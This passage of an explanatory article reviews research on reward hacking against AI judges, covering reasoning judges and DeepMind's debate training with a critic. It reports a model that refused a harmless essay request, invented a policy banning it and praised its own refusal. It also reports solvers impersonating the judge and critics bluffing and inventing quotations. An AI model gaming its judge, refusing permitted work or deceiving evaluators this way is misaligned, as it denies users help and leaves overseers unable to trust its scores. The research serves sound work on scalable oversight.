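If all of the reward model's attempts reach the wrong verdict, they all earn zero, and the algorithm has nothing to learn from. The system then shows the reward model which points it missed or got wrong, without revealing the right verdict, and lets it try again. The average of 6 did not contain this kind of information. Removing these retries lowered average accuracy across seven benchmarks from 70.3% to 69.3%. Removing the bonus lowered accuracy to about 68% and raised the share of correct verdicts with unreliable critiques from 17% to 26%.

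All of these studies used AI models to compare the critiques with human ones. No published experiment seems to have tested whether people auditing a reward model find more of its errors when they read its critiques than when they see only its scores. Critiques could help, since praise for emojis is an obvious sign that a reward model is responding to the wrong things. But an auditor might accept a wrong verdict because the critique sounds convincing, as people often did with AI explanations in other experiments.

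### When the judge reasons and is still fooled

A reward model can do well on a fixed test and still fail in training, because training keeps pushing the other model toward outputs that exploit the reward model's weaknesses. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied whether a judge that reasons before it scores is harder to exploit. They treated the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct and trained smaller judges to reproduce them on a scale from 0 to 9. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first.

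On a fixed test, the two types of judge performed similarly. One judge that marked immediately scored 87.8 for agreement with gpt-oss-120b, and one that reasoned first scored 89.3, where 100 is perfect agreement. They had very different effects in training. Models trained with the immediate judges eventually got almost perfect marks from those judges, but their marks from gpt-oss-120b fell, which is typical reward hacking. Models trained with the reasoning judges got high marks from both those judges and gpt-oss-120b.

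A user asked one high-scoring model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The model refused, invented a policy that banned such essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. The researchers inspected more than 100 of its outputs and found the same strategy throughout. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a separate benchmark, where the model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons.

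The reasoning judges had learned to imitate both gpt-oss-120b's marks and its reasoning. Reasoning judges without this training were hacked in the same way as the immediate ones. Learning to copy gpt-oss-120b's reasoning may also have given the judges its weaknesses, which could be why the trick worked on both. Giving an immediate judge a written list of criteria for each task improved its agreement slightly but did not prevent reward hacking.

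A person could see from a single output that the model had refused a harmless request, but nothing in the scores revealed it.

### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) reported the Google DeepMind experiment, which added an opponent. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge provides the reward.

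The researchers trained a solver, a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, on competition mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The solver started slightly below that level but soon passed it, as a new AI system might surpass the older one that supervises it. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure the solver's real progress.

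In the baseline, the judge read the solver's solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, a critic first read the solution and argued against it, and the judge read both before voting. The same model acted as solver and critic, with different instructions for each. If the solver won six of the eight votes, its reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. For comparison, the researchers also trained a solver with rewards based on the true answers.

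| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% | Accuracy falls |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy holds |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on true answers:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

Without a critic, the solver's accuracy fell after its peak while its reward kept rising. This decline matters more than the two-point gain because developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and may train well past it.

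The researchers tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts all of them plus 15 of the 25 wrong ones. The solver's average reward is then 0.90 and the coefficient is 0.58. If the solver learns to make wrong solutions more convincing, so that the judge accepts 23 of the 25, the reward rises to 0.98 and the coefficient falls to 0.25, although the solver is no better at mathematics. In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one.

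The baseline solver used crude tricks. By 30% of the way through training, it was impersonating the judge or a critic in about 90% of its solutions, and later in almost all of them. It also used authoritative language and sometimes declared the problem flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

### What the judge read before voting

The debate also produced a number. The algorithm received 0.75 for six votes out of eight, with or without a critic, and never processed the argument. The difference was in what the judge read before voting.

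An ideal judge could have worked out everything in the critique from the solution. The critique helped because this judge was weaker than the solver and could be misled. This fits Xu and colleagues' account of usable information from the opening section, in which processing material can make it more useful to a reader with limited abilities.

Other changes to what the judge read did not help. The solver learned to exploit the judge even faster when the judge chose the better of two solutions. When the solver had to write its solution in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell quickly.

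The critic may also need to train alongside the solver. In preliminary tests, debates with critics that did not learn did no better than the baseline. But Kenton and colleagues also cite an experiment that selected the best of several attempts instead of training. Adding a critic improved accuracy there, but optimising the critic added little.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The solver learned more slowly in debate because the researchers used a learning rate four times lower and only half of each batch trained the solver's role. This could account for part of the delay in reward hacking. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

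A test with a deliberately weakened judge gives further evidence that the argument itself mattered. This judge could not reason privately and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. It stayed most reliable when it read a solution, a critique and the solver's rebuttal, less so without the rebuttal, and least with the solution alone. When the weakened judge read all three, the solver became almost as accurate as it had with the normal judge and a critique. In preliminary tests, a rebuttal had not helped the normal judge.

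### Critics that win by bluffing

Training rewards the critic for persuading the judge, whether or not its objections are sound. In early runs without a length limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. The solver's accuracy then collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. If the judge rejects every solution, right and wrong ones get the same reward, so the solver has nothing to learn from.

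The researchers fixed this by penalising critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The critic still wrote in bold and capitals and complained about trivial ambiguities in the problems. Some critics had instructions to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training they rarely did. With the weakened judge, critics also invented quotations from the solution.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the ideal critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They accept that the critic may lie, because developers discard it after training and keep only the solver. A length limit that stops the critic from winning by writing more may also stop it from explaining a subtle mistake.

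The critic could recognise more errors than it could persuade the judge to accept. In a separate test, the researchers used the true answers to train a critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. Saunders and colleagues found a similar gap between how well a model scored summaries and how well it critiqued them.

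Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment in which critics did mislead the judge. That experiment used easier problems, most of which the solver could already solve, and limited how long the solver could reason. Critics learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge became less reliable, but the solver's accuracy still rose.

A judge that wrongly rejects many solutions can still be useful for training if the algorithm compares attempts with one another, as GRPO does. Suppose misleading critiques cut the judge's acceptance rate from 90% to 30% for right solutions and from 40% to 10% for wrong ones. Right solutions still receive more reward on average, so training still favours them. In signal detection terms, a change in the judge's criterion (how readily it accepts solutions) may do little harm in training if the judge can still tell right solutions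 from wrong ones. But a person who relied on the same judge to accept or reject each solution would lose most of the right ones.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examined when a critic improves a judge's verdicts on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, but it did not train any models on those verdicts. Its critics could agree or disagree with a proposed answer, so they never had to attack a good one. In three of the five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge, the critic gave the judge real information, and the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers while rejecting about as many right ones as before.

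In the other two pairings, the critic made no clear difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise its objections instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few for a general rule, but developers could check for both problems before using a critic in training. Rebuttals added almost nothing to the initial critique in any pairing, so a critique alone may be enough for a judge that can check claims.

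The paper argues that accepting wrong answers does more damage in training than rejecting right ones, because rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. This argument is weaker for algorithms that compare attempts with each other. If the judge accepts three attempts and wrongly rejects a fourth, the fourth gets a negative advantage, and the algorithm makes that correct solution less likely.

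Earlier attempts to train debaters also had mixed results. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the judge's votes for a lone consultant rose from 36% to 50% during training, but most of the quotations in the consultant's second speech repeated those in its first. The consultant became more convincing without offering much more evidence. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, trained models on a debate procedure with theoretical backing and found problems with its incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

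### Where people would come in

People can't read the millions of attempts a model may make in training, so Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect them to design the debate's rules, audit samples of the results and revise the rules when something goes wrong. The DeepMind researchers did this when they read transcripts, found that the critics were shouting and bluffing, and limited the length of critiques.

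They also had an answer key, which developers won't have for essays, research plans or advice. For such tasks, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful AI judge, kept out of training, in place of an answer key. Such a judge could also be wrong. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the larger model took no part in scoring the attempts during training either, yet it gave high marks to invented policies and needless refusals.
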